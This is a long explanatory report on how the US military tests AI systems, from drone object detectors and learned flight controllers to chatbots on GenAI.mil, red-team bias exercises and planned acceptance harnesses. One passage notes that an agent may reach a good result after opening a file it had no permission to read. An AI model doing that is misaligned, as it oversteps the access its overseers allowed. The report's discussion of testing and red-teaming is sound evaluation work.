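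Compression can change a model's behaviour without any retraining. In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026), Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues converted a ship detector to 8-bit numbers so it could run on a satellite's computer. On a test set of 1,596 vessels, misses rose from 267 to 394, and recall fell from 83.8% to 76.1%. Precision rose slightly because the compressed detector was less confident and raised fewer false alarms. The engineers could recover most of the missed ships by accepting less confident detections, but would then get more false alarms.

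The conversion in *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), a study of measuring cucumbers with cheap computers, failed completely. It put box positions, which run up to 640, and confidence, which runs up to 1, on a single scale with steps of 7.71. A confidence of 0.85 therefore rounded to zero, and the detector never reported a cucumber. The converted detector was 2.4 times as fast as the original and about a quarter of the size, so an engineer who checked only speed and memory would have missed the failure. One test image would expose this fault, but testers need a good dataset to notice a loss of eight points in recall.

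A new camera or a new enemy truck changes the images a model receives, even when the model file stays the same. DoD's developmental guidebook calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past" and says an evaluation must apply beyond the versions testers tried.

### What the manual requires after fielding

Under the Department of Defense manual, operational testing must keep pace with the model's development and continue while troops use the system. The programme manager must write a sustainment plan with criteria that trigger new operational testing. The manual mentions new sensors, new data feeds and changing threats as reasons to measure performance again, but it sets no thresholds. For the drone, the triggers might be any retraining, a different camera or onboard computer, a move to a new region, or a five-point drop in recall.

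The programme manager who writes these triggers also pays for the tests they set off, and so has a reason to write few of them. Lugo and Davis followed an imaginary targeting programme through the department's software acquisition rules in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026). They found that the rules only partly specify when drift or retraining should lead to a new authorisation, and warned that programmes might treat major model changes as ordinary software updates. One author made all the judgements, and their list of documents examined does not include the 2024 manual. The manual requires triggers but leaves their content to the programme, so the warning still applies.

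Test plans must track versions and explain how changes in performance relate to earlier tests. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of slides from 2024, recommends model registries, which are databases that track each version. The slides say that testing "cannot stop at deployment" and that testers should expect their first metrics, and their first split of data between training and testing, to be wrong. This advice is realistic, but revising the metrics or data makes versions harder to compare. If testers improve their image set in April, they can't compare April's recall directly with March's. They need to run the March detector on the April images, which they can do only if they kept the model file.

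The DoD guidebook recommends keeping test data from throughout a system's development. It also says programmes must keep paying for test teams and equipment that they would normally cut back after fielding.

### Drift monitoring and rollback

The manual tells test agencies to enable timely detection of data drift but doesn't specify a method. Drift is hard to detect because nobody marks the trucks in field video, so testers can't calculate recall from it. They can count alarms, but this detects one kind of error much better than the other.

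In a place where 1 image in 1,000 contains a vehicle, the detector with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate raises about 1,089 alarms in 100,000 images, or about 28 hours of flying at one image a second. If the false alarm rate doubles, the count rises to 2,088, which is easy to notice. If the enemy adopts new camouflage nets and recall halves to 45%, the count falls only to 1,044. That drop is hard to notice, because chance alone would typically move the count by about 33, and a flight over different terrain would move it much further.

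People could search the images that raised no alarm, but even after recall had halved, they would find only about one missed vehicle per 1,800 images. It would be easier to park a few of the Army's own trucks under nets each month and fly the drone over them. This would measure recall directly, but only against nets the Army knows about.

The manual also directs the agencies to support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and a return to an earlier model or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem. Returning to an earlier model works well when an update caused the problem. If April's detector misses trucks that March's found, the platoon can reload the March file. Reloading helps much less with drift, because the earlier models were also trained before the new nets appeared. After a camera upgrade, the March file may work worse than it did in March, so testers also need to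 check the fallback version on current hardware.

### The cost of starting again

If no test evidence carried over between releases, each release would need 299 trials without a failure to show 99% reliability with 95% confidence. Monthly releases would need 12 × 299 = 3,588 trials a year.

For the detector alone, that means 3,588 new and independent scenes, which is expensive but possible. For the whole drone, each trial is a mission. A platoon flying four missions a day would need 75 days to complete 299, and by then the contractor would have delivered two more versions. The Army would need three platoons flying every day of the year to keep up. If the drone had to meet the 30-day target for deploying vendors' latest models, one platoon could fly 120 missions, and even if all of them succeeded, they would show a reliability of only about 97.5%.

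The Army should probably release fewer versions of the complete drone. But a unit that has just encountered a new kind of camouflage can't wait 75 days for a detector that recognises it, so testers need a way to reuse what they already know.

### Giving old trials partial credit

Virginia Tech researchers working for the Director have studied Bayesian methods, in which testers start with an estimate from earlier data and update it with each new result. According to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), testers can give the earlier data less weight when the system or its environment changes. The team applied these methods to the reliability of the Army's Stryker armoured vehicles and to a hypothetical torpedo. It found that the methods help combine data from different stages, but that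 the results depend on careful, justifiable assumptions.

A simplified example shows how much the weight given to old trials affects the number of new ones needed. Suppose the March detector passed 299 trials, and the testers count each as half a trial of the April detector. They then need about 150 new trials without a failure, and a year of monthly releases takes 1,949 trials. If they count each old trial as 0.8 of a new one, they need only 60 new trials per release, and the year takes 959.

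Suppose the April retraining damaged the detector and its true reliability is now 97%. It would pass a test of 299 new trials about once in 9,000 attempts, a test of 150 about once in 100, and a test of 60 about once in six. These calculations don't determine which weight the testers should use. An engineer can argue that a Stryker with a new gearbox has the same engine as before, but nobody can make that argument about the inside of a retrained network. A programme with a long series of releases could at least estimate the weight from how closely each version's results had matched the previous one's.

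Conservative Bayesian inference is more cautious. It considers every starting assumption that fits the assessor's stated beliefs and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites work that applies this method to a new system when evidence suggests that it is better than the old one. The ImageNet result is a reason for care here, because a model can improve on average and still get worse in the conditions that matter most to a particular unit.

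### Regression sets and automated tests

A regression set is a fixed collection of cases that testers run on every version. The old and new detectors are tested on the same images, so the test is equally hard for both, and testers can look at each truck that the old version found and the new one missed. If an update breaks 1 in 100 of the detections that used to be right, 299 images that the old version got right have a 95% chance of revealing at least one broken detection, assuming the images are independent. The set needs plenty of examples of each important condition, or it could miss new errors that occur only in, for example, forests at dusk.

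CDAO's slides describe software that runs a model's test plan automatically, so the drone's testers could score each new detector overnight. But a fixed set of test images becomes less useful as the contractor learns what is in it. A pass then shows that old faults have not returned, and testers still need new images to check for new faults.

Automation helps little with the platoon trial. Scouts who have used the March detector for months know that it mislabels sheds as trucks, and they ignore those boxes. If the April version handles sheds well but mislabels trailers as trucks, the scouts' experience will mislead them until they learn the new version's errors.

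### An argument that shows what an update invalidates

An assurance case links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. The drone's case might include the claims that the detector finds vehicles, that scouts catch its mistakes and that the platoon can keep the drones flying for a week. When something changes, the testers follow the links to see which claims the evidence no longer supports.

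| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that could still stand |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on snow scenes | Recall and false alarms in all conditions; scouts' reliance on the boxes | Radio range, battery life, repair times |
| Compression for a smaller computer | Old and new versions compared on the same images; speed and power use | Checks of the training data |
| New camera | Recall and false alarms in all conditions; weight and power use | Radio range |
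| New enemy nets, same detector | Recall against the nets; a platoon trial against them | Results for uncovered vehicles |

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues from CDAO, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, proposes a process built on such cases. A programme first defines its claims, the evidence they need and who will accept them. It then tests and improves the system until those people accept the main claim, which is that within its defined scope the system will do what it is meant to do without unacceptable risk. After fielding, the programme monitors the system, controls versions and reassesses the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear.

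According to the paper, this should speed up fielding because programmes would know in advance what they had to show and could reuse documents from safety, cyber and test reviews. This is plausible, since separate offices do ask for overlapping reports. But the paper gives no example of a programme that saved time, and it acknowledges that practical use will require more detail.

The framework also does little to ensure independent review. It sets no pass marks and assigns no roles. A system counts as assured once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence and accept the case, so a programme manager could write modest claims and pick friendly reviewers. Independence would have to come from other rules, such as the Director's approval of test plans.

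The framework requires a new assessment after a "major" change but does not say what counts as major, and it lists retraining as a common modification for each programme to manage. It also gives no rule for deciding which evidence remains valid after a change. The links in an assurance case show which claims depend on the detector, but not whether those claims are still true of a new detector. Retraining can change any parameter in the detector's network, so it puts every result that depends on the detector in doubt.

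The case would still save the Army from repeating weeks of radio and battery tests, and the testers could rerun the image tests automatically. That leaves the platoon trial, which is expensive and depends on the detector. If the April version's boxes matched the March version's on nearly every image, the testers could reasonably argue that scouts would use both versions in the same way. If the answers differed on 155 images in 1,000, as they did in the ImageNet example, the testers would have to send the platoon out again.

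Kapusta and colleagues, the manual and CDAO's slides name no fielded programme that carries evidence from one version to the next in this way.

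## What have the test agencies done with real AI-enabled systems?

Rules for testing learned components are much easier to find than test results. The public results are also hard to compare, because news reports use "test" for developmental tests, independent operational tests and demonstrations, in which a developer or military unit chooses the conditions and shows that a system can work in them. Most of the public cases are demonstrations or developmental tests.

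### Maven

Project Maven's object detectors closely resemble the imaginary drone's. The testers who held back the weaker update were independent of the vendors but part of Project Maven, so they did good developmental testing rather than an independent operational test.

Maven also reached its users outside the standard process for buying major programmes. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the study for the Air Force, the service added Maven to its Distributed Common Ground System, an intelligence-processing network already in the field. Software added years after the decision on full production has no initial operational test scheduled, so someone has to decide that the addition is a big enough change to need a new test.

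The best-known performance figures for Maven come from a user. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. A drop in snow would be expected if the detector had few snowy training images. But the figures don't show whether "correctly" refers to recall or precision, or how many tanks were involved, and the models may have changed since. The figures also compare the software with a person, whereas an operational test would compare analysts with and without the software. A detector that finds 60% of tanks could still be very useful if it searches a hundred times as much ground as an analyst.

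The Director's oversight list of September 2025 has no entry under Maven's name, and the Director's annual reports for fiscal 2024 and 2025 have no article on it. A classified evaluation may exist, or testers may have covered Maven as part of a larger system. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the two reports whether Maven has passed an independent operational test. Maven now also contains language models, which would need their own tests.

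### Aircraft flown by learned controllers

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter modified so that its computers can imitate other aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School flies it at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Starting in December 2022, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test controllers trained to dogfight by reinforcement learning in simulation. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, at distances down to about 600 metres. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the controller off, but DARPA said they never needed to during the dogfights. Officials declined to say which side won more often.

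DARPA counted 21 flights, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The changes show how quickly the team could work, but they limit what the flights can show about reliability. Even if one unchanged controller had flown all 21 flights without a failure, the result would show, with 95% confidence, only that its reliability was at least about 87% per flight. These flights used a series of different versions, so they provide weaker evidence about the last one.

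The Test Pilot School belongs to the Air Force Test Center, which does developmental testing, so professional testers planned and flew the trials. But these were research flights. The Air Force was not preparing to buy the X-62A, and test pilots are not typical users. The 2024 manual also does not cover this case, because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

On 25 July 2023 the Air Force Research Laboratory flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a small uncrewed jet, for three hours over the ranges at Eglin with machine-learning software in control. The laboratory had developed the software itself, first in simulation and then on the X-62A, and it also announced the result. The demonstration showed that the software could fly the jet within a set of safety limits and solve a tactical problem chosen for the occasion, but it did not measure how often the software fails.

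The Air Force wants to use such software in Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. These aircraft are on the Director's oversight list, and the first two prototypes flew in August and October 2025. The Director's latest annual report has no article on them, but it covers the year that ended in September 2025, when only one had flown. The flights so far can't show whether a fighter pilot would do better in combat with two of these aircraft than without them.

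### The guidebook for systems that act on their own

Developmental testers of these aircraft have had the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) as their own guide since September 2025. It covers military systems that act physically and independently, whether their behaviour comes from machine learning or from complicated rules that people wrote. It excludes decision aids that don't act, so it applies to Collaborative Combat Aircraft but not to Maven. Like the department's other guidebooks, it is not binding.

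The guidebook focuses on what happens when no operator is in continuous control. A pilot makes up for many gaps in an aircraft's specification without anyone noticing. For example, a pilot has a fair idea of what a requirement to "avoid unnecessary risk" means, but a tester of an uncrewed jet has to turn it into something measurable. The guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, subjective or untestable. It also notes that responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

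The guidebook sets out 13 specific challenges and 29 methods, with a table that matches them. Several of the methods would look familiar to the people who flew the X-62A:

- **Surrogate platforms.** Testers put the software in a different vehicle first. A crewed aircraft is a good choice because a pilot can take over.
- **Code isolation.** Engineers keep critical software apart from the rest, so that an error in a new search routine, for instance, can't reach the flight controls.
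- **Task-based certification.** Officials approve a system for particular tasks, much as an instructor signs off a student pilot. They might clear the reconnaissance drone to follow a road by itself before they let it search a town.
- **Cognitive instrumentation.** Testers record what the system perceived and decided as well as where it went. Without this, they can't tell whether a drone turned away from a truck because it missed the truck or because it judged the approach too dangerous.

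These methods help most with finding and containing faults. They still leave performance unknown in untested scenarios, which the guidebook lists as one effect of "black box" components.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that testers share case studies to build the kind of institutional knowledge they already have about crewed aircraft. It also recommends that the Pentagon revise its test safety policies for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Losing an uncrewed aircraft costs money but need not kill anyone, so testers could push it closer to failure. That is sensible over an empty range, but less so where a crash could hurt people on the ground.

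### Target recognition in armoured vehicles

The Army has been trying out software that helps vehicle crews find targets since at least 2020. The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* describes an October 2020 demonstration of ATLAS on the Griffin I, a General Dynamics testbed vehicle. Algorithms processed images from an infrared sensor and sent the results to a screen. The vehicle carried a self-loading 50 mm cannon. The event showed that engineers could make the parts work together, but a demonstration like this can't measure how many targets a tired crew would miss in rain.

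A later Army project, AiTDR, concentrates on detecting general classes of target rather than recognising specific ones. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army wants target recognition and detection algorithms with machine learning* explains that software for recognising specific targets needs a huge set of images covering different terrain, lighting, viewing angles and partly hidden vehicles, and still struggles with new targets and with known targets in new conditions. The Army wanted a reliable AiTDR system by 2026.

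Looking for any "vehicle" rather than a particular tank is a reasonable trade. The detector is less likely to miss an unfamiliar model, but the crew must work out whether the vehicle is enemy, friendly or civilian. A test of the detector alone would count all three as correct detections. Operational testers would also have to measure how often the crew misidentified the vehicle and how long the decision took.

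In late 2025, the Army's 4th Infantry Division used target recognition in an experiment with a prototype command system. Its commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said they had spent the previous week training the models, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*. A division that can train models in a week could respond to new camouflage before the enemy changed it again. However, a model trained just before an exercise may learn mainly from the vehicles and terrain used in that exercise. If 2,000 training images show the same ten tanks, the model may recognise those tanks very well and others badly.

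The other case involves BAE Systems, which makes the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle. In December 2025 Breaking Defense reported that the company was training a recognition model on artificial images from the VBS4 simulator and installing it directly on Bradleys. BAE planned to introduce the model at an Army event at Fort Hood the following month and to put it on the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle for a later exercise. A company representative said the model made soldiers "way more effective". The exercises could show whether soldiers liked it and whether it kept working in a moving vehicle, but measuring effectiveness would require comparing similar crews with and without it.

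Independent testers of the BAE model would also need real footage. If the simulator makes a tank's engine look hotter than it is, the model may learn to identify tanks by a bright patch that real tanks don't have. It would still pass a test on images from the same simulator, because those images would contain the same mistake.

The Director's oversight list includes the Bradley, its planned replacement the XM30, the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle and the Abrams tank. The list doesn't show whether the Director will also examine recognition software. That probably depends on whether the Army makes the software a formal part of a vehicle programme or lets units keep borrowing it for exercises.

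### What the Director's annual reports reveal about AI

DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* and *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) contain articles on dozens of individual programmes, but none on Maven, Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the XM30, the X-62A or the XQ-58A. Both have articles on uncrewed systems such as the MQ-25, a tanker drone that will fly from aircraft carriers. But whether an aircraft is crewed is a poor guide to whether it uses AI, because an uncrewed aircraft can follow ordinary programmed rules and a crewed one can contain a learned component.

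The 2025 summary gives totals for the year's 28 evaluations of individual systems. Some evaluations did not cover every question, often because early testing had produced too little data.

| Question | Systems judged | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the testing adequate? | 26 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Is the system effective? | 11 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Is it suitable? | 13 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Is it survivable? | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

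The summary attributes none of these verdicts to a learned component. It lists common problems such as immature software, poor reliability, weak networks and insufficient training, but has no separate category for AI. If a detector missed camouflaged trucks, the failure could be counted under poor performance in some operating conditions, along with a radio that failed in the mountains. Readers therefore can't tell from the totals whether AI-enabled systems do better or worse than others.

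The Director would first have to know which systems contain AI. CNAS warns of "hidden AI", which users and testers may not know is there, and recommends contract terms that require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new concerns. With that information, the Director could publish a count of AI-enabled systems under oversight and their results. The oversight list had 265 systems in September 2024, according to DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for that year, and 173 a year later, after a review removed some programmes and merged others.

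Some of the reasons for inadequate testing in 2025 would matter a great deal for learned components. In some cases, the version tested did not represent the one in the field. In others, troops received a system early without any prior operational testing. DOT&E also rejected one master plan and one test plan that year because the programmes lacked the resources to check their simulations properly. The summary doesn't name the programmes. Checking simulations properly matters for learned controllers because much of their training happens in simulation, and testers can fly only a small share of the situations they might encounter.

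The Director's office also completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing the survivability of AI systems. The annual report lists it by title as complete but includes none of its findings.

More is public about the office's research. In 2024, DOT&E held a workshop on how to measure troops' trust in autonomous and AI systems. It also developed example cases for testers to work through on a shared test harness. In 2025, the unit that supplies testers with intelligence on enemy weapons studied 38 AI-enabled projects in electronic warfare and produced 19 reports. Their subjects included adaptive test environments and models of adaptive enemy equipment. Adaptive environments are more realistic, but they make results harder to compare. For example, if a simulated enemy radar changes its behaviour in response to a jammer, the jammer may face a different problem when the test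 is repeated.

### How the services compare

Courtney, the Navy officer whose proposals on contracts appeared earlier, compared how the Army, Navy and Air Force acquire AI, but did not include the Marine Corps. The paper mostly describes tools and processes for building and buying AI. Testers can use these, but they are not test methods from the services' operational test agencies.

| Service | What it has | What gets in the way |
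|---|---|---|
| Army | Experience of fitting AI into vehicles and other platforms | Each platform's programme shapes its own AI test plan, so two programmes may separately develop similar software |
| Navy | A government-owned software factory for ships' combat systems, and a task force that tried out uncrewed boats with AI in the Middle East | The tools suit naval warfare and would need substantial re-engineering elsewhere |
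| Air Force | A step-by-step guidebook on acquiring AI, written with MIT | The guidebook is informal, and programme offices use it inconsistently |

Courtney calls the Navy perhaps the most mature adopter of the three, based on its software infrastructure and experiments. That judgement doesn't draw on test results, so it doesn't mean the Navy's AI works better or its testers are stricter.

All three services also need a security authorisation before they can run software on their networks, and getting one routinely takes three to six months or longer. The Army may need separate authorisations for its office networks and its field equipment. The authorisation covers whether software is safe to connect and doesn't replace a test of whether the drone's detector finds trucks.

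The paper's most important finding for testers is that each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough. The services have no common rules on which statistical methods are valid, how large a sample must be or which attacks testers must try. Courtney gives the example of an AI system that the Air Force has certified to predict faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would start from scratch and would not have to read the Air Force's results.

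Some of that repetition is justified. Ships' turbines have different sensors and work in salt air, so the Air Force's error rates may not apply to them. But the Navy could reuse checks of the software, records of earlier failures and much of the test design. Courtney doesn't compare the services' thresholds, so it is hard to tell how much they differ.

Courtney proposes a joint certification board with three levels of scrutiny. Office software would get an automated check within 72 hours. Tools for intelligence analysis, logistics and maintenance would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them. Weapons and other safety-critical systems would go through the full process in the 2024 manual.

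The middle level could suit the maintenance example, but it is riskier for a detector like the drone's, which might well count as an aid to intelligence analysis. Fifteen days is about as long as the two-week platoon trial, in which even a perfect record would show a reliability of only about 95%. That is useful evidence if the Navy is borrowing the Army's drone for similar terrain, but much too little if it wants to find small boats, because hardly any of the Army's evidence would concern boats. The board would need to classify each request by how much the new use differs from the old one, as well as by how dangerous the system is.

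Courtney also wants every programme to attack its own model before putting it into a larger system, and says the 2024 manual does not require this as a formal stage of model testing. The manual does require such attacks in survivability testing. The proposal would still help, because a contractor can retrain a weak model more cheaply before it is in a vehicle.

The services may resist a joint board. Courtney expects Navy testers in particular to object to a ruling that an Army-certified model meets naval standards, and suggests returning certification to the services if the board misses its own deadlines during its first 18 months. That would keep the board working quickly, but it would also give its members a reason to approve doubtful cases as a deadline approached.

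### Ranges, data and people

Even with a common standard, the services would lack some of what they need to apply it. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's 2025 annual report, lists several gaps. Testers need people skilled in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risks of AI-enabled systems. They need places where several uncrewed systems can operate together safely, with radio frequencies set aside for them and instruments to record what happens. They also need credible simulated ranges where they can test the real software and hardware of autonomous systems.

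The Air Force has plenty of capacity for conventional testing. The 412th Test Wing at Edwards alone flies more than 1,900 test missions a year, according to the National Academies. But many of the aircraft that will carry AI would first need equipment to record sensor data in a form engineers can use for training and testing. Some makers of self-driving cars save data selectively, keeping the moments when the software and the human driver disagree. The reconnaissance drone could similarly save the video whenever a scout rejects a box or marks a truck that the detector missed. This would give testers a steady supply of difficult cases, though not of the trucks that both the scout and the detector overlooked.

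Commercial systems for monitoring and retraining models also tend to be designed for a fast, constant connection to a data centre. Forward units often won't have one in a war, and the National Academies committee knew of no off-the-shelf product that met the Air Force's needs. It expected some forward units would have to retrain and retest models themselves, with small computers and in poor conditions. Such a unit would be developer, tester and user at once, and the nearest independent tester might be on another continent.

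## How are generative models tested before the military uses them?

Most people in the Defense Department are now more likely to use a chatbot at work than an object detector. In December 2025, 54 days after the launch order, the department opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial language models, which are learned components that produce text. Google's Gemini was among the first. Executive Gov lists xAI's models as a later addition and OpenAI's ChatGPT as due to follow. By August 2026 the site had 1.7 million users, who had built 100,000 custom agents on it, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026). An agent is a language model that carries out a series of steps, such as searching files and filling in forms, with little supervision.

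The 2024 manual excludes generative AI from its AI-specific rules, but generative AI tools still need security approval. DefenseScoop reported that every tool on GenAI.mil is cleared for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. A model with that clearance could still make up facts, such as the range of a missile.

Language models also run on classified networks, where some help choose targets. During Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), the software generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

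### Why a written report is harder to score than a box

Suppose again that the drone's contractor adds a language model that turns the detector's boxes into a report for the company commander. Testers can score a box by checking whether it contains a truck. A report is harder to score, because two good officers would write different reports from the same video and both could be right. A model may also give five accurate answers to the same question but word them differently enough to change what a reader understands.

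Testers can partly solve this problem by splitting each report into claims they can check, such as the number of trucks, their location and their heading. If a report contains 20 claims and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, only 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of reports will be entirely correct. Some errors hardly matter, but a wrong grid reference could send artillery fire onto a village. Checking claims also misses omissions. A report that leaves out an ambulance in the middle of the column may contain no false claims, so someone who knows the job still has to compare it with the video.

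Agents can fail at more points. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right will complete a 50-step task without a mistake in about 60% of attempts, or more if it corrects its own errors. It may also produce a good result after opening a file it had no permission to read. Testers therefore need a record of the agent's actions as well as its answer.

Unlike the detector, which has one job, GenAI.mil is used for whatever jobs its users choose. Showing 99% reliability takes 299 trials per agent, so testing 100,000 agents would take almost 30 million trials, and an update to the underlying model would put all the results in doubt. Nobody will run that many trials, so a sensible tester would rank the agents by how much harm they could do and concentrate on the most harmful, which requires a list of what the agents are for.

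Vendors seldom disclose their training data, so testers can't check whether the data includes their test questions. Testers usually can't keep a copy of the model either. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop that the company does not share its model weights (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*). A vendor that hosts the model also controls when it changes.

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gave DefenseScoop the example of xAI's Grok, which praised Hitler in 2025. Khlaaf attributed this to xAI staff changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. A test result therefore applies to a combination of weights, instructions, connected tools and documents, and testers need to record all of these.

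Public benchmarks, which are shared sets of questions with a scoring rule, offer little help in testing models for military work. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, counted 54 benchmarking studies of language models in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2% concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity. The count comes from a simple search of a public repository, so it leaves out classified work, where many military tests would be. It still shows that a programme office can't simply download a good test of, say, logistics planning.

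### Scale AI and the first test framework

In February 2024 CDAO gave Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares training data for AI developers, a one-year contract to develop a method for testing language models. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* (2024), people from the department would help write prompts and good answers to them, and layers of reviewers would check that each answer was as good as one would expect from a person in the military. These pairs would form holdout datasets, much like the independent test dataset for a detector. One intended use was organising the findings of after-action reports, which units write after an operation or exercise.

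Scale would then run existing models on the datasets and write model cards showing where each did well or badly. Officials wanted to automate as much of this as possible to have a baseline for every new model soon after it arrived. They also wanted models to eventually alert CDAO when they strayed from the subjects they had been tested on.

Keeping test questions secret is a good way to test models whose training data is undisclosed. The weak point is relying on Scale AI to prepare them, because the company had also partnered with OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, whose models were obvious candidates for testing. Scale AI also announced that, under the contract, it would integrate the benchmarks into its own test platform, which could make it harder for the department to change testers later.

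In March 2025 Scale also became a supplier when the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chose it to lead Thunderforge, a project that uses AI agents for military planning. Executive Gov (2025) reported that Scale would provide agents and "GenAI test and evaluation capabilities" under the contract, with Microsoft and Anduril as partners. The Washington Times (2025) compared this job with the previous year's testing work, as a sign of how priorities had shifted.

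A company that writes the questions for a test of its own product can, even in good faith, choose tasks that its agents happen to do well. It will also know which faults the test is likely to miss. None of this shows that Scale skewed a test. In 2024 the company had experience in evaluating language models that few government testers had, and a supplier should test its own product. The ban on developers helping to set the criteria applies to formal operational tests, but a prototype like Thunderforge may reach users long before it has such a test, if it ever has one. The department could reduce the conflict of interest by keeping the questions on its own servers and having people with no stake in Thunderforge choose them and score the answers.

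### Bounties and red teams

CDAO also paid outsiders to look for faults. The software firms ConductorAI and Bugcrowd ran its first bias bounty from 29 January to 27 February 2024. The bounty aimed to find unknown risks in language models, starting with open-source chatbots, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). Participants had to show how a bias could matter in the department's work. One participant, writing as securingdev, called it a pioneering effort in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*.

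A larger exercise that autumn tested language models for military medicine. CDAO and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence invited doctors, other clinical staff and healthcare analysts to try three popular models on two tasks: summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical adviser. More than 200 people volunteered. They used fictional patients, and the organisers hid the models' names so nobody would favour a familiar brand. Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) reports more than 800 findings of possible biases and vulnerabilities.

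That is about four findings per participant, but we can't calculate an error rate without knowing the number of attempts. The rate would be roughly one in five if each person tried 20 prompts, and one in 50 if each tried 200. Participants were also looking for failures, so even the true rate would be a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary clinical use. Red teams are good at finding kinds of failure that the organisers might not have thought of, and this one did. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases'* (2025) reports that a spokesperson told reporters these included demographic bias, but would not describe them further or name the models.

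Officials also planned to build benchmark datasets from the findings, which may be the more lasting product, and use them to test future vendors' tools. If one model gave worse advice when the fictional patient was a woman, testers could give every later model the same case. CDAO was also writing a playbook to help other parts of the department run their own exercises.

### A toolkit for developers and a federal test centre

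In December 2024, two days after the Director's manual excluded generative AI, CDAO released a toolkit for it. The toolkit guides project leaders through each stage of development with questions and assessments, and adds 33 tools for generative AI to the office's earlier responsible AI toolkit, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). Its most useful feature may be a screening guide for deciding whether generative AI suits the job. For example, a unit that needs to add up fuel consumption would do better with a spreadsheet.

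The people who fill in the toolkit want the project to go ahead, so the toolkit can improve their work but can't replace an outside test.

Elsewhere in the government, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates leading models before and after their public release. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models in classified settings, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

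A centre that tests models before release could give the Pentagon its results on the first of the 30 days allowed for deployment. But its agreements concern the models' general capabilities and security. A finding that a model resists attempts to extract dangerous knowledge would not show whether it can summarise an intelligence report without changing the meaning. The centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, started a separate programme in July 2026 to compare AI models on particular kinds of work. It begins with quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026), so the military still has to test models on military tasks itself.

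### The acceptance test the Pentagon wants to buy

The clearest 2026 description of an acceptance test for new models comes from a request to companies. In March, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked them to propose a test harness and a set of government benchmarks under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. The harness would run each new model through the benchmarks on release and report the scores. It would work on networks up to top secret and on computers with no outside connection. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) and Peck's *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) give the main requirements.

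| Requirement | What it could mean for the drone's report writer |
|---|---|
| Break a capability into measurable tasks | Score counting, locating and describing vehicles separately |
| Define what a good score is | Set the acceptable rate of wrong grid references before the test |
| Resist gaming | Replace questions regularly and keep them from vendors |
| Compare people alone, AI alone and both together | Have scouts write reports with and without the model |
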